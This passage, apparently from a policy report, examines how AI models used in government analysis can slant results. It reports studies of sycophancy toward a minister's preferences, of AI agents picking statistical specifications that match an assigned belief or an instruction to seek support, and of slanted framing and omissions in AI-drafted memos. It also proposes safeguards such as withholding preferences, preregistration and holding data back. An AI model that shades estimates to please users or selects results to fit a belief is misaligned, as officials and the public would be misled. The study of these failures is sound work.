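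Withholding the minister's preference works better, because a model can't adapt to a preference it has no sign of. An official can leave out the minister's name and wishes, and ask "How much heat illness do breaks prevent?" instead of asserting that they prevent a lot. *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that the phrasing of a request affects how sycophantic the answer is. But AlgorithmWatch found official training material that advises officials to add context such as "this is for Minister X".

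Stored information can also reveal the preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. They report that Jain et al. (2025), who collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people, found that models agreed more when given either past conversations or a stored profile. A minister who spends two hours a day with a chatbot can't withhold much from it, so someone else should request the estimates from a different account.

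Only indirect evidence supports asking for the strongest opposing case. Bhalla and Gligorić had models work out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and then answer. This cut the shift to almost nothing in most of the models. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 1.40 to 0.02 on the most certain prompts. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which already leaned against the user, leaned further that way. In a policy memo, that would understate the benefits of whatever the minister favours. The method also differs from asking for an opposing case after the memo is finished, which gives the minister some useful objections but leaves a slanted estimate unchanged.

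The most promising arrangement separates facts from advice. One session gets the documents and the question, but not the secretary's preference, and produces a table of estimates. Another gets that table and the secretary's goals, and drafts the recommendation. An assurer then checks that every number in the memo matches the table and looks for missing numbers, because the second session can still leave out an awkward row. Both sessions can use the same model, since the protection comes from what each is told. Christian and Mazor tested something similar by giving a model the answer that a copy of itself had produced without the biasing information. Sycophancy fell sharply, though the models sometimes overrode the copy's answer in the user's favour. Isley and colleagues found that models could be more considerate without becoming more deferential if they formed their own judgment first. Neither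 study used policy memos.

### The same pressure on officials

Officials also shade their advice to suit the people they work for. Their careers may depend on it, and the analyst and the assurer both answer to the commissioner. A model has no career to protect, but it also isn't bound by a professional code and can't resign or take a concern to an auditor. An official who lowers an estimate from 20 percent to 16 to please a secretary knows the original figure, but if a model lowers it, an official may pass on the 16 in good faith.

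Wide use of one model can also skew many analyses in the same direction. Ten economists under pressure will probably respond in different ways, and one of them may object. But if they all give the same model the same hint, they may all get 16 percent, and the secretary will take that for a consensus.

A model is much easier to test than an economist, who would remember a question asked 15 times. A department can still get a rough human comparison by dividing its analysts at random into three groups, giving each group a different version of the 40 questions, and calculating the shift in the same way. If the analysts' estimates move by 10 percent and the model's by 6, replacing the analysts with the model would reduce the slant, even though the model exceeds the 5 percent limit. Withholding the secretary's preference from both would be better.

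## Testing whether a data analysis was chosen for its result

In a paired-prompt test, the model works from documents supplied by the evaluators. When a department analyses its own data, the analyst also chooses which records to use, what to measure and which statistical method to apply, and each choice can change the estimate. An analyst who tries many combinations and reports the one the secretary will like best can produce a report with no false statements or coding errors.

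### One dataset, many defensible answers

A specification is one complete set of those decisions. The choice of specification can greatly affect the result, as Breznau, Rinke and colleagues showed in 2022 when they had 73 research teams use the same international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), who later gave AI agents the same task, report in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that the teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. Among the statistical models from a random sample of 20 teams, about 22 percent showed a significant fall in support, 19 percent showed a significant rise, and the rest showed neither.

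The teams could disagree this much without anyone making a mistake. The survey asked whether government should provide six things, such as jobs, housing and health care, and a team could study any one of them or an average of them all. It could measure immigration by the share of residents born abroad (the stock), by recent arrivals (the flow) or by the change in the flow. That makes 7 × 3 = 21 combinations. With three sets of countries, two common types of regression, and the option of adjusting for lasting differences between countries, there are 21 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 252 specifications, not counting the choice of survey years and control variables.

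AI agents also disagree when nobody has given them a view. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) asked 150 agents whether daily trading in a large American stock fund had changed between 2015 and 2024. Ninety agents measured trading in dollars and found that it grew about 6 percent a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell about 5 percent a year. Both answers can be right, because the fund's price rose.

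Smaller decisions can also change an estimate. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) asked models 480 times to analyse a Canadian province's records of government appointments. Identical instructions produced different estimates, mostly because the models sorted records or handled missing values differently. This happened even at the setting meant to remove most of the randomness from a model's output. A disagreement between two analyses is therefore not enough to accuse anyone of choosing one for its result.

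### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether a belief in the prompt affects which result an agent reports. They gave the immigration question to Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6. Half of the agents had instructions describing a scientist who wants tougher immigration laws and thinks that immigration weakens support for welfare. The other half had instructions describing a scientist with the opposite views. Every prompt asked for a rigorous analysis, and none asked for a particular result.

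Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, with all its earlier results in view, and then chose one of the 100 as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each belief and did the same for three other questions, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. One run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The agents' findings tended to match their assigned beliefs. The agents estimated how much welfare support changes with each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population, and the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. The gap among human researchers with opposing views was 2.8 points, so the agents reproduced 72 percent of it (calculated from unrounded figures). Opposing beliefs also produced gaps on the other three questions.

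The human figure comes from a 2026 reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau. Miao and colleagues used the 42 teams in it that had a clear view on immigration. The figure is open to some dispute because the original study found no strong link between the teams' beliefs and their results.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two groups of agents still reached opposing conclusions, and the 0.8-point gap between them can only have come from the agents' choices.

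The agents also diverged much more than people in how certain their results looked. Analysts often judge certainty by the Z statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. The two groups' average Z statistics differed by 5.7 among the agents and by 0.6 among the human teams.

Review did not catch the problem. A different model, GPT-5.4, checked the 160 reports for serious errors of method and passed 137 of them (86 percent). It passed both sides about equally often, and all the gaps above come from reports that passed. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 reports (78 percent). These rates are rough, because the human reviewers often disagreed and an AI agent had already repaired some statistical faults. Even perfect reviewers would have struggled, because they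 saw a summary of one specification and nothing about the other 99. An assurer who receives only a final report cannot see the other specifications either.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs produced nearly identical results on all four questions. Their results diverged over the next nine rounds as the two groups tried different specifications, and diverged further when each agent selected its main finding.

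The agents' notes show how this happened. Two agents with opposing beliefs used a simple method, and both found that support for welfare was slightly lower where there were more immigrants. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence. The pro-immigration agent suspected that lasting differences between countries had distorted the result, and planned to adjust for them. Both responses are defensible, and the second may well be better statistics. But an agent that questions only the results that contradict its beliefs will tend to keep changing the analysis until the result supports them.

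Some choices consistently shifted results in one direction. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants mostly gave negative results, while those that used the flow were more likely to give positive ones. The pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using the flow. Either measure is defensible, since voters may react to how many immigrants live in the country or how many have just arrived.

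Publishing all 100 results would therefore show whether the agent had picked an unusual result from its own list, but not whether the list itself leaned toward the belief. A reader would also need results from agents with the opposite belief, or with none, to check for that lean.

### An experiment in which a belief changed little

Alizadeh and colleagues gave the same question to newer models, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt that assigned it the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In another 20 runs, they told the agent to try several defensible approaches and choose the results closest to the hypothesis.

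| Prompt | Claude Code runs that found the hypothesis "supported" | Codex runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Instruction to seek support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The belief changed some of the agents' choices of countries and methods but barely changed their estimates. The average effect moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents, a change slightly away from the belief and far too small to matter. The rise from 2 to 5 verdicts could be due to chance.

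Telling Claude Code to seek support for the hypothesis raised its rate of "supported" verdicts from 10 to 90 percent, but its estimates hardly changed. The share that were negative and significant rose from 19 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent drew different conclusions from similar numbers. People do something similar without being told to. In the original study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

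A decision rule defines in advance which results would count as support for the hypothesis. One of Claude Code's plans, for example, required a significant fall in support on at least four of the six policies. When Claude Code was told to seek support for the hypothesis, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least 10 of those 12 runs ended in "supported". Alizadeh and colleagues see the missing rules as the main cause. But 18 of the 20 runs ended that way, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule reached the same verdict. In one run, the agent decided afterwards that it was enough for 16 of 18 estimates to point in the right direction. A rule that the agent writes for itself therefore seems to give little protection, and an official should write it instead.

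### Why the two experiments may differ

The repeated rounds are probably the most important difference between the two experiments. Miao and colleagues made each agent revise its work nine times and reminded it of its perspective each time. Alizadeh and colleagues had each agent write a plan and carry it out, without reminders or required revisions. The designs are most alike in the first round of the Miao study, when its agents also produced nearly identical results.

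The studies also counted different results. Miao and colleagues compared the single result each agent chose, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which would hide any selection. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in the Miao study was already visible in the averages for the later rounds.

Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt. About 71 percent of the acceptable specifications that Miao and colleagues collected gave a negative estimate anyway, so there may have been little room for a belief that immigration lowers support to change the results. Miao and colleagues also used a different model, described the belief at greater length, and encouraged the agent to trust its own judgment about which findings were credible. No published study appears to have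 varied these features one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Two other studies have findings on the effect of beliefs that are closer to those of Alizadeh and colleagues. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) used four older models to run 4,946 analyses of three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference, while encouraging the agent to search for support made a large one. The share of "supported" verdicts differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical prompt and the one that most strongly encouraged searching.

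Bertran and colleagues also had an AI auditor read the complete record of every run. It rejected 57 percent of the runs with the strongest encouragement to search and 23 percent of those with a neutral prompt. Rejecting these runs narrowed the difference in verdicts but did not remove it.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Code and Codex. Miao and colleagues describe the result as similar. In their summary, ordinary requests and hints about the expected direction shifted estimates modestly, but prompts that explicitly pushed for inflated estimates produced them.

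There is good evidence that a request to find support can often steer agents, and departments should forbid such requests. The evidence on belief alone is mixed. The experiments in which it had little effect don't reassure me much, because work in a department is often more like the ten rounds than the single plan. An official reads a result, says it looks low, and asks for another version.

### Fixing the analysis before anyone sees the result

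Suppose ten states already require rest breaks in hot weather, and the labour department has injury claims from all fifty. It wants to know how much the breaks reduce heat illness. Before an AI agent gets access to the data, an official can write down each decision about the analysis and the reason for it.

| Decision | What the plan fixes | What someone else might defend |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Claims for heat illness | All injury claims on hot days |
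| Workers | Farming and construction | Everyone who works outdoors |
| Years | 2015 to 2025 | The same years without the pandemic |
| Comparison | Each state before and after its rule, against states without one | States with and without a rule in the same year |
| Hot day | Above 32°C | The hottest tenth of days in each state |
| Decision rule | The rule "pays for itself" only if the estimate is above 17 percent, the break-even point, and its 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero | Any significant fall in illness |

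A plan that fixes only some choices in advance still leaves room to choose an analysis for its result. When Miao and colleagues fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration, agents with opposing beliefs still reported different results because they could choose the countries, years, controls and method.

If a model also produces some of the data, for instance by sorting accident reports, the plan has to cover that step. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the choices to fix in advance, including the model, the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of retries and how software turns answers into data. Twelve prompt wordings, three models and four sampling settings make 144 possible versions of the data before the statistical analysis begins.

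Researchers call this kind of advance commitment preregistration, and it works only if nobody has already seen the result. When an analysis costs $1.68, an official can easily run it first and write the plan afterwards. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for research that uses language models, since anyone can try a released model before registering a plan. It proposes registering the plan for the next model, which nobody outside the developer can have tried. Similarly, a department could register its plan before next year's claims arrive, or the statistics office could withhold the data until it receives the plan.

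### Keeping every result and holding some data back

Sometimes a department wants the agent to search for a method because nobody knows which will work best. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, shows how to do this openly. An agent looked for better ways to combine 23 forecasters' predictions of economic growth in the euro area. It could edit only one file. A separate program that the agent was not allowed to change scored each attempt, and a log recorded every score, including those of failed attempts. After the search ended, Shin tested the winning method once on data from 2017 to 2025 that the agent had never been given.

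Shin ran three searches, with 661 attempts in all. In the table, 1.00 is the error from simply averaging the forecasts, so lower numbers are better.

| Search | Attempts | Error on the data the agent searched | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.81 | 1.09 |

All three methods beat the simple average on the data the agent searched, but the third did worse than the average on the later data. The other two still beat it there but did less well than on the searched data, and with only 36 quarters to test, neither improvement was statistically significant. Shin also warns that the model may have learned about the later period in training. The log was also useful because it showed the agent drifting from the method it was supposed to tune.

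A policy estimate is harder to check this way because nobody observes the true effect of rest breaks, so no program can score an attempt against it. The department can still withhold some states' data from the agent. If the effect appears only in the states the agent searched, the search probably produced it. If it appears in both groups, something other than the rules could still have caused it, such as safety campaigns that began at the same time.

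The department can also test the process on shuffled data, like the data in the immigration experiment. It can randomly reassign which states have a rest-break rule, run the whole process on the false data, and repeat this 20 times. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one run should report a significant effect by chance. If five or more do, the process is probably finding effects that do not exist.

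### Showing where the reported result falls

Suppose the agent reports a 24 percent reduction in heat illness. The department then has other agents, some with opposing beliefs and some with none, produce 200 analyses that pass a review of their methods. Six of the 200 show a reduction of 24 percent or more.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring this with the m-value, the share of acceptable analyses with a result at least as extreme as the reported one. Here it is 6/200, or 0.03. The m-value compares different methods on the same data, whereas the more familiar p-value is how often chance variation in the data would produce so extreme a result under a single method if there were no real effect. A highly significant result can still have a poor m-value if it disappears under most other specifications.

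The 0.03 is one-sided, which suits a question whose direction the department stated in advance. By default, Miao and colleagues double the smaller tail to count both directions, which gives 0.06. A department should choose between the two versions before it sees the results, especially if it treats 0.05 as a warning line.

Two hundred analyses also give only an approximate answer. If they are independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent. Specifications from the same agent tend to resemble each other, so 200 analyses from two agents would give a much less reliable estimate than 200 from forty agents. Cost is not a major obstacle, since Miao and colleagues spent about $100 on a reference set of 4,392 acceptable specifications for the immigration question.

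An m-value of 0.03 means that an honest analyst who picked one of the 200 analyses at random would get a result this high 3 percent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 3 percent chance the effect is real, or a 97 percent chance that somebody cheated. A high m-value does not guarantee that the result is correct, because all 200 analyses may share the same flaw in the data.

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 specifications from the human immigration study. If specifications were chosen at random, 5 percent of the m-values would be below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5 percent overall and 40 percent among the statistically significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

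Another possible explanation is that the agents, which define the range of plausible analyses, leave out methods that people have good reasons to use. This possibility is also the m-value's weak point. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried. Similarly, none of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents measured change from one period to the next as a ratio, which is common among human analysts. Agents running on different models also tend to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet 4.6 agents used one statistic and all of the Opus 4.6 agents used another.

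Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with GPT-5.4, and the two sets agreed on 93 percent of the judgments about which human results fell below 0.05. This suggests that the choice between those two agents doesn't much affect these judgments, but it provides little information about methods that both agents overlook.

A more basic objection predates the m-value. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a February 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica argued that specifications are not random draws from anything, so counting how many give a certain result has no clear meaning. Miao and colleagues partly accept this, since they define the m-value only relative to a stated way of generating analyses. But whoever chooses how the analyses are generated can change the m-value. If the department added 40 analyses of farm workers alone,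 and 20 of them found a reduction of at least 24 percent, the m-value would rise from 0.03 to 26/240, or 0.11, with no change in the evidence.

A low m-value should therefore prompt a question, not automatic rejection. The 24 percent might come from one of the few analyses that compare each state with itself before and after its rule, and that may be the best design available. If the plan gave that reason before anyone saw the results, the department can defend the figure. If the reason appeared only afterwards, the minister should see the whole range of results. Suppose the middle result of the 200 is 14 percent. Using the earlier figures of $7 billion in harm and $1.2 billion in costs, the rule has a net benefit of $480 million a year at 24 percent and a net loss of $220 million a year at 14 percent.

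## Finding slant in wording, omissions and options

Even if the department's estimate is sound, the memo presenting it can mislead the minister without a false sentence. Its wording, emphasis, omissions and choice of options can all favour one side, which is called hidden framing.

### One result, several true sentences

Suppose a study of roofers found that 5 percent fell ill from heat in a summer without rest breaks, and 3 percent in a summer with them. An analyst could report this result in at least five ways.

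| Sentence in the memo | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Breaks cut heat illness by 40 percent | (5 − 3)/5 |
| Workers without breaks are 67 percent more likely to fall ill | (5 − 3)/3 |
| Breaks mean 2 fewer cases in every 100 workers | 5 − 3 |
| Fifty workers need breaks to prevent one case | 100/2 |
| The share of workers who stay well rises from 95 to 97 percent | 100 − 5 and 100 − 3 |

All five are correct, but the first two make the rule sound much more effective than the last. A relative figure also hides how common the illness is. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 percent is "40 percent lower" too, though it spares only 2 workers in 1,000. Absolute figures can make a large effect sound small. Two in 100 would be 40,000 illnesses a year across the 2 million workers the rule covers.

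A memo can also present the rule's cost of $600 per worker as $2.40 per working day, $1.2 billion a year, or $30,000 for each illness prevented. Pairing "40 percent" with "$2.40 a day" makes the rule look better than pairing "2 in 100" with "$1.2 billion". A department can remove much of this slant by requiring every memo to give both risks out of 100, the number of people affected, the range of uncertainty, and costs and benefits over the same period.

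A standard format cannot fix the other choices. If the memo adds an extreme option, such as a break every 20 minutes, the minister's proposal looks moderate. If it counts medical bills but not the pay workers lose when employers shorten shifts, the rule looks better for workers than it is. A minister in a hurry may read the growers' study on the first page and never reach the union's on the fourth. The worst omission might be a single fact, for instance that the summer with breaks was also cooler.

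### Three sources of slant

A model can pick up slant from its training, standing instructions or the documents an official attaches. Standing instructions, often called a system prompt, are text that the vendor or agency places before every request, usually where the official can't see it.

| Source | Example in the heat memo | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and later tuning | The model describes harm to workers at length and costs to growers in a line | Give the same request and documents to models from different developers, with no standing instructions |
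| Standing instructions | A hidden line tells the model to stress burdens on business | Obtain the text, then run the request with it and without it |
| Documents supplied | Four of the five attachments come from growers | Replace some with the union's documents, then change the order |

As in a paired-prompt test, the evaluator should change one source at a time and run each version several times.

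The slant a model acquires in training seems to arise mostly in the later tuning, according to research cited by Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) in *From Values to Benchmarks*, so a vendor's update could change it. Persuasive language in supplied documents might also influence a model's answers. For that reason, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, removed the preambles from parliamentary motions before showing them to models. An official can't do that with a policy file, which may consist largely of submissions meant to persuade the minister.

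### How far models lean

Chen and colleagues asked eight general-purpose models to vote on 2,701 Dutch motions, 10,584 Norwegian ones and 2,480 Spanish ones. They used the parties' votes and experts' ratings of where each party stands to derive a formula that places any voting record on an economic scale and a cultural one. They conclude that the models are left-leaning or centrist in all three countries and biased against right-conservative parties.

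The Dutch results are milder than that conclusion suggests. The models scored about 4 to 6 on an economic scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), which is close to the middle. On the cultural scale they scored about 5 to 6, nearer the Christian Democrats than the progressive parties, which scored 1 to 2. The models were also small or old, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2.

One-word votes can also mislead because a model that answers "for" too readily will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, whatever their politics. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) provides some evidence of this tendency. It had nine models draft or improve social media posts on contested topics, and in one example the model systematically shifted the opinions in the posts toward "in favor". Some of what looks like a political lean may therefore be a tendency to approve of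 proposals.

Other methods suggest the same slant as the votes, but each has a weakness. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models predicted the votes of members of the European Parliament more accurately for left-leaning and centrist groups, but this may only mean that their training data included more about those groups. Samson and colleagues cite questionnaire studies in which commercial models' answers were closest to the positions of left and green parties, but such questionnaires have only a few dozen statements, and rewording one can change the answer. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that models may also adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking.

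Together, these studies are fair evidence that models released up to about 2025 lean modestly to the left. They don't show how a current model would describe the costs of a heat rule. Samson and colleagues treat as an open question whether a politically biased model frames policy documents in a detectably different way.

### What government and laboratory tests cover

Samson and colleagues built their benchmark, Grip on LLMs, for the City of Amsterdam and other Dutch public bodies. It rates 31 models, working in Dutch, on factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost and openness about training data. It does not measure political bias, which the city's advisory board considered important but less urgent. The social bias tests look for stereotypes about age, disability, gender and origin, partly through simulated hiring decisions, so a model could pass them all and still leave small farms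 out of a memo.

The honesty test is more relevant to hidden framing. It has 530 prompts where the model should admit a limit, for instance because the question rests on a false premise or gives too little information. GPT-5 had the highest factuality score, 0.76, but the lowest honesty score, 0.14, while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. A model that rarely admits something is missing could turn a one-sided file into a memo that looks complete. The researchers switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the scores may not apply to the models as officials use them. Price did not predict social bias, so a department can't expect to avoid it by buying a more expensive model.

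Some developers test their own models for political even-handedness, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published their methods in late 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and a second model compares how fully and willingly it answered each. OpenAI's test poses questions on the same topics in neutral and politically loaded wording and grades the answers for faults such as one-sided coverage. In both, the company chooses the topics, the sides and the grader. A pair of answers can also be balanced while both leave out the same group. A department has good reason to reject a model that scores poorly, but a good score is only weak evidence that a particular memo is even-handed. Rerunning the tests with the department's own policy questions would help.

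### Whether a slanted draft changes the reader

Officials may not notice slant in a first draft and edit it out. The best evidence that people often don't comes from a paper by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues in *Science Advances*. Its abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a social issue, such as the death penalty or votes for felons, while an assistant suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that the shift was about 0.5 points on a 5-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions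 shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had more effect than ready-written arguments, and that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

People also edit AI drafts lightly. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and a model turned each view into a paragraph. Asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23 percent of the time, and most changes were minor. Some of the untouched paragraphs were probably accurate, but *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) suggests another reason, based on 19 interviews and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading and judging the AI's suggestions took over from thinking of ideas, and the writers felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

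A warning about bias can also make people discount accurate information. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with GPT-4.1 an economic misconception they held. Telling them that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28 percent less effective at correcting the misconception, even though what the model told them was accurate. A standard label saying that a draft "may contain bias" could do the same, and it does not help an official find the slanted sentence.

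None of these experiments involved officials with a file of evidence and a colleague checking their work. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites the one closest to a government decision, in which politically biased models changed how people allocated resources as well as what they thought. Officials' knowledge of the subject may make them harder to sway than the participants, though lack of time may make them easier to sway. Until officials are tested, a department should assume that the person who worked from the draft is badly placed to spot its slant.

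### The US rules on "unbiased AI"

The American government has tried to deal with slant through its contracts. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models built on two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

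In December 2025, OMB's director issued a memo on how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires terms on both principles in new contracts and, where practicable, in existing ones. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency may also ask for the system prompt, the vendor's bias tests and tools for comparing models. The memo repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

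The newest text is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government. It took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Covington. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the two principles, and the June draft required them to ensure compliance (Jenner & Block, *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*). The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that put accuracy and objectivity first, and must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias. But the government may test the model for "unsolicited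 ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. A GSA clause can't repeal an executive order, so agencies still have to follow both principles.

There is a good case that these rules protect neutrality. One vendor's hidden instruction could slant memos in dozens of departments, and an individual official can do little to make the vendor reveal it. The order lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their judgments, so it does not force every model to give the same answers. It also responds to failures such as an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. The memo's language is restrained. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) found that the memo reads more like guidance for high-risk contracts, and that "woke" appears only in the order's title.

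The order's principles arguably let the government in power define neutrality, since the order's examples all come from one side of politics. Its definition of DEI includes the use of concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are also subjects of research. Suppose Latino farmworkers die of heat more often than other workers. A memo on the heat rule should report that and examine the possible causes, including discrimination. A vendor worried about its contract might tune its model to avoid the subject. That would violate the truth-seeking principle, but unless the government published its test, outsiders could not tell which principle the test had enforced. The software industry group BSA raised a related objection in its comments on the clause, asking for widely available tests in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards".

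The disclosure rules and the truth-seeking principle are worth keeping under any administration. The power to test for whatever factors the government chooses is dangerous, because a later administration could use the same wording against the opposite views. Publishing the test questions, scoring rules and results would reduce that danger, especially if each question had a counterpart from the other political side.

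Even well-enforced contract rules would miss much of the slant in an AI-generated memo. The OMB memo mentions system instructions that an agency can customise, but it sets no limits on what the agency writes in them and has no rule on which documents an official attaches.

### A procedure for finding slant

The department therefore has to examine the analysis itself. For a memo that will inform a major decision, it can use four checks.

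1. Before anyone sees a draft, write a checklist of affected groups, realistic options and findings that any fair memo would mention. Fourie and colleagues advise asking at every stage whom the model is likely to under-represent, and looking for that information outside the model.
2. Have models from at least three developers draft the memo from the same documents, several times each, and mark every draft against the checklist.
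3. Ask a model to rewrite the chosen draft in support of the opposite conclusion, using only the attached documents and changing no facts. Compare the two versions line by line.
4. Give the memo and the documents to people who disagree about the policy. Have each list omissions and loaded phrases separately, then answer every point in writing.

For the heat rule, the second step might produce these invented results, with five drafts from each model.

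| Checklist item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs to small farms | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Option of shade and water only | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Studies in which breaks had little effect | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Workers paid by the amount they pick | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Model B seems prone to leaving out the cheaper option, and a department that used only model B might never have noticed. All three models mostly leave out the studies with weak results. The evaluator can attach those studies and run the request again. If they now appear, the original file probably lacked them, and if they don't, the models are playing them down. The last row shows why people have to write the checklist. Workers paid by the amount they pick might lose earnings during a break, but none of the 15 drafts mentions these workers, so comparing the drafts would never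 have revealed the gap.

The reversed rewrite is best at exposing slanted wording. If "breaks cut illness by 40 percent" becomes "breaks spare only 2 workers in 100", the memo should give both figures. If the rewrite mentions that the summer with breaks was cooler, the analyst should add that fact or record a reason for leaving it out. The evidence may favour one side, so the final memo need not take a position halfway between the two versions. A weak rewrite is some evidence that it does, but models sometimes argue a strong case badly, so someone who disagrees with the memo should try to improve the rewrite.

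The reviewers in the fourth step could be the growers' economist and the union's economist or, if the memo is confidential, officials from the agriculture and health departments. Before reading the memo, they should write down what they expect a fair one to contain. This only partly protects them from being swayed by the memo. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people committed to an answer about whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They switched in about a third of the cases where it disagreed with them.

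Nobody appears to have tested whether reviewers using these four checks together find more slant than a careful editor would. A department could test this by having someone outside the team plant 30 faults, such as a missing option or a relative figure without its baseline, in ten old memos. One group of reviewers would use the checks and another would just read carefully. If the first group finds 24 of the faults and the second finds 12, the checks are probably worth the extra hours. If both find about 20, the department can drop the checks that turned up no faults.

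## Reviewing, signing and disclosing AI-assisted analysis

Nearly every safeguard described so far relies on a person to notice what is wrong with a draft, and people often fail to. Expert reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues passed 78 percent of the AI analyses they judged, and British adults seldom edited an AI's version of their own political views. Officials may do better with the sources open beside them and worse with only an hour left before a deadline.

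### What helps a reviewer find errors

General warnings about bias did not protect the people in the autocomplete experiments, so telling an official to "check this carefully" probably won't achieve much either. A narrower task gives the reviewer something to compare the draft with. A reviewer who is asked whether the heat memo is sound can only form an impression, but can give a definite answer if asked to find the page where a study reports the 20 percent.

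Staff at Britain's Government Actuary's Department worry about "credible incorrectness", Alderson writes in *Making artificial intelligence work professionally in the Government Actuary’s Department (GAD)*. The term means output so well written that experts miss mistakes they would otherwise catch. Staff split complex judgments into small steps, which makes problems easier to spot, and demand stronger evidence and more human oversight as the stakes and difficulty rise. This is practitioners' advice, and Alderson reports no test of it.

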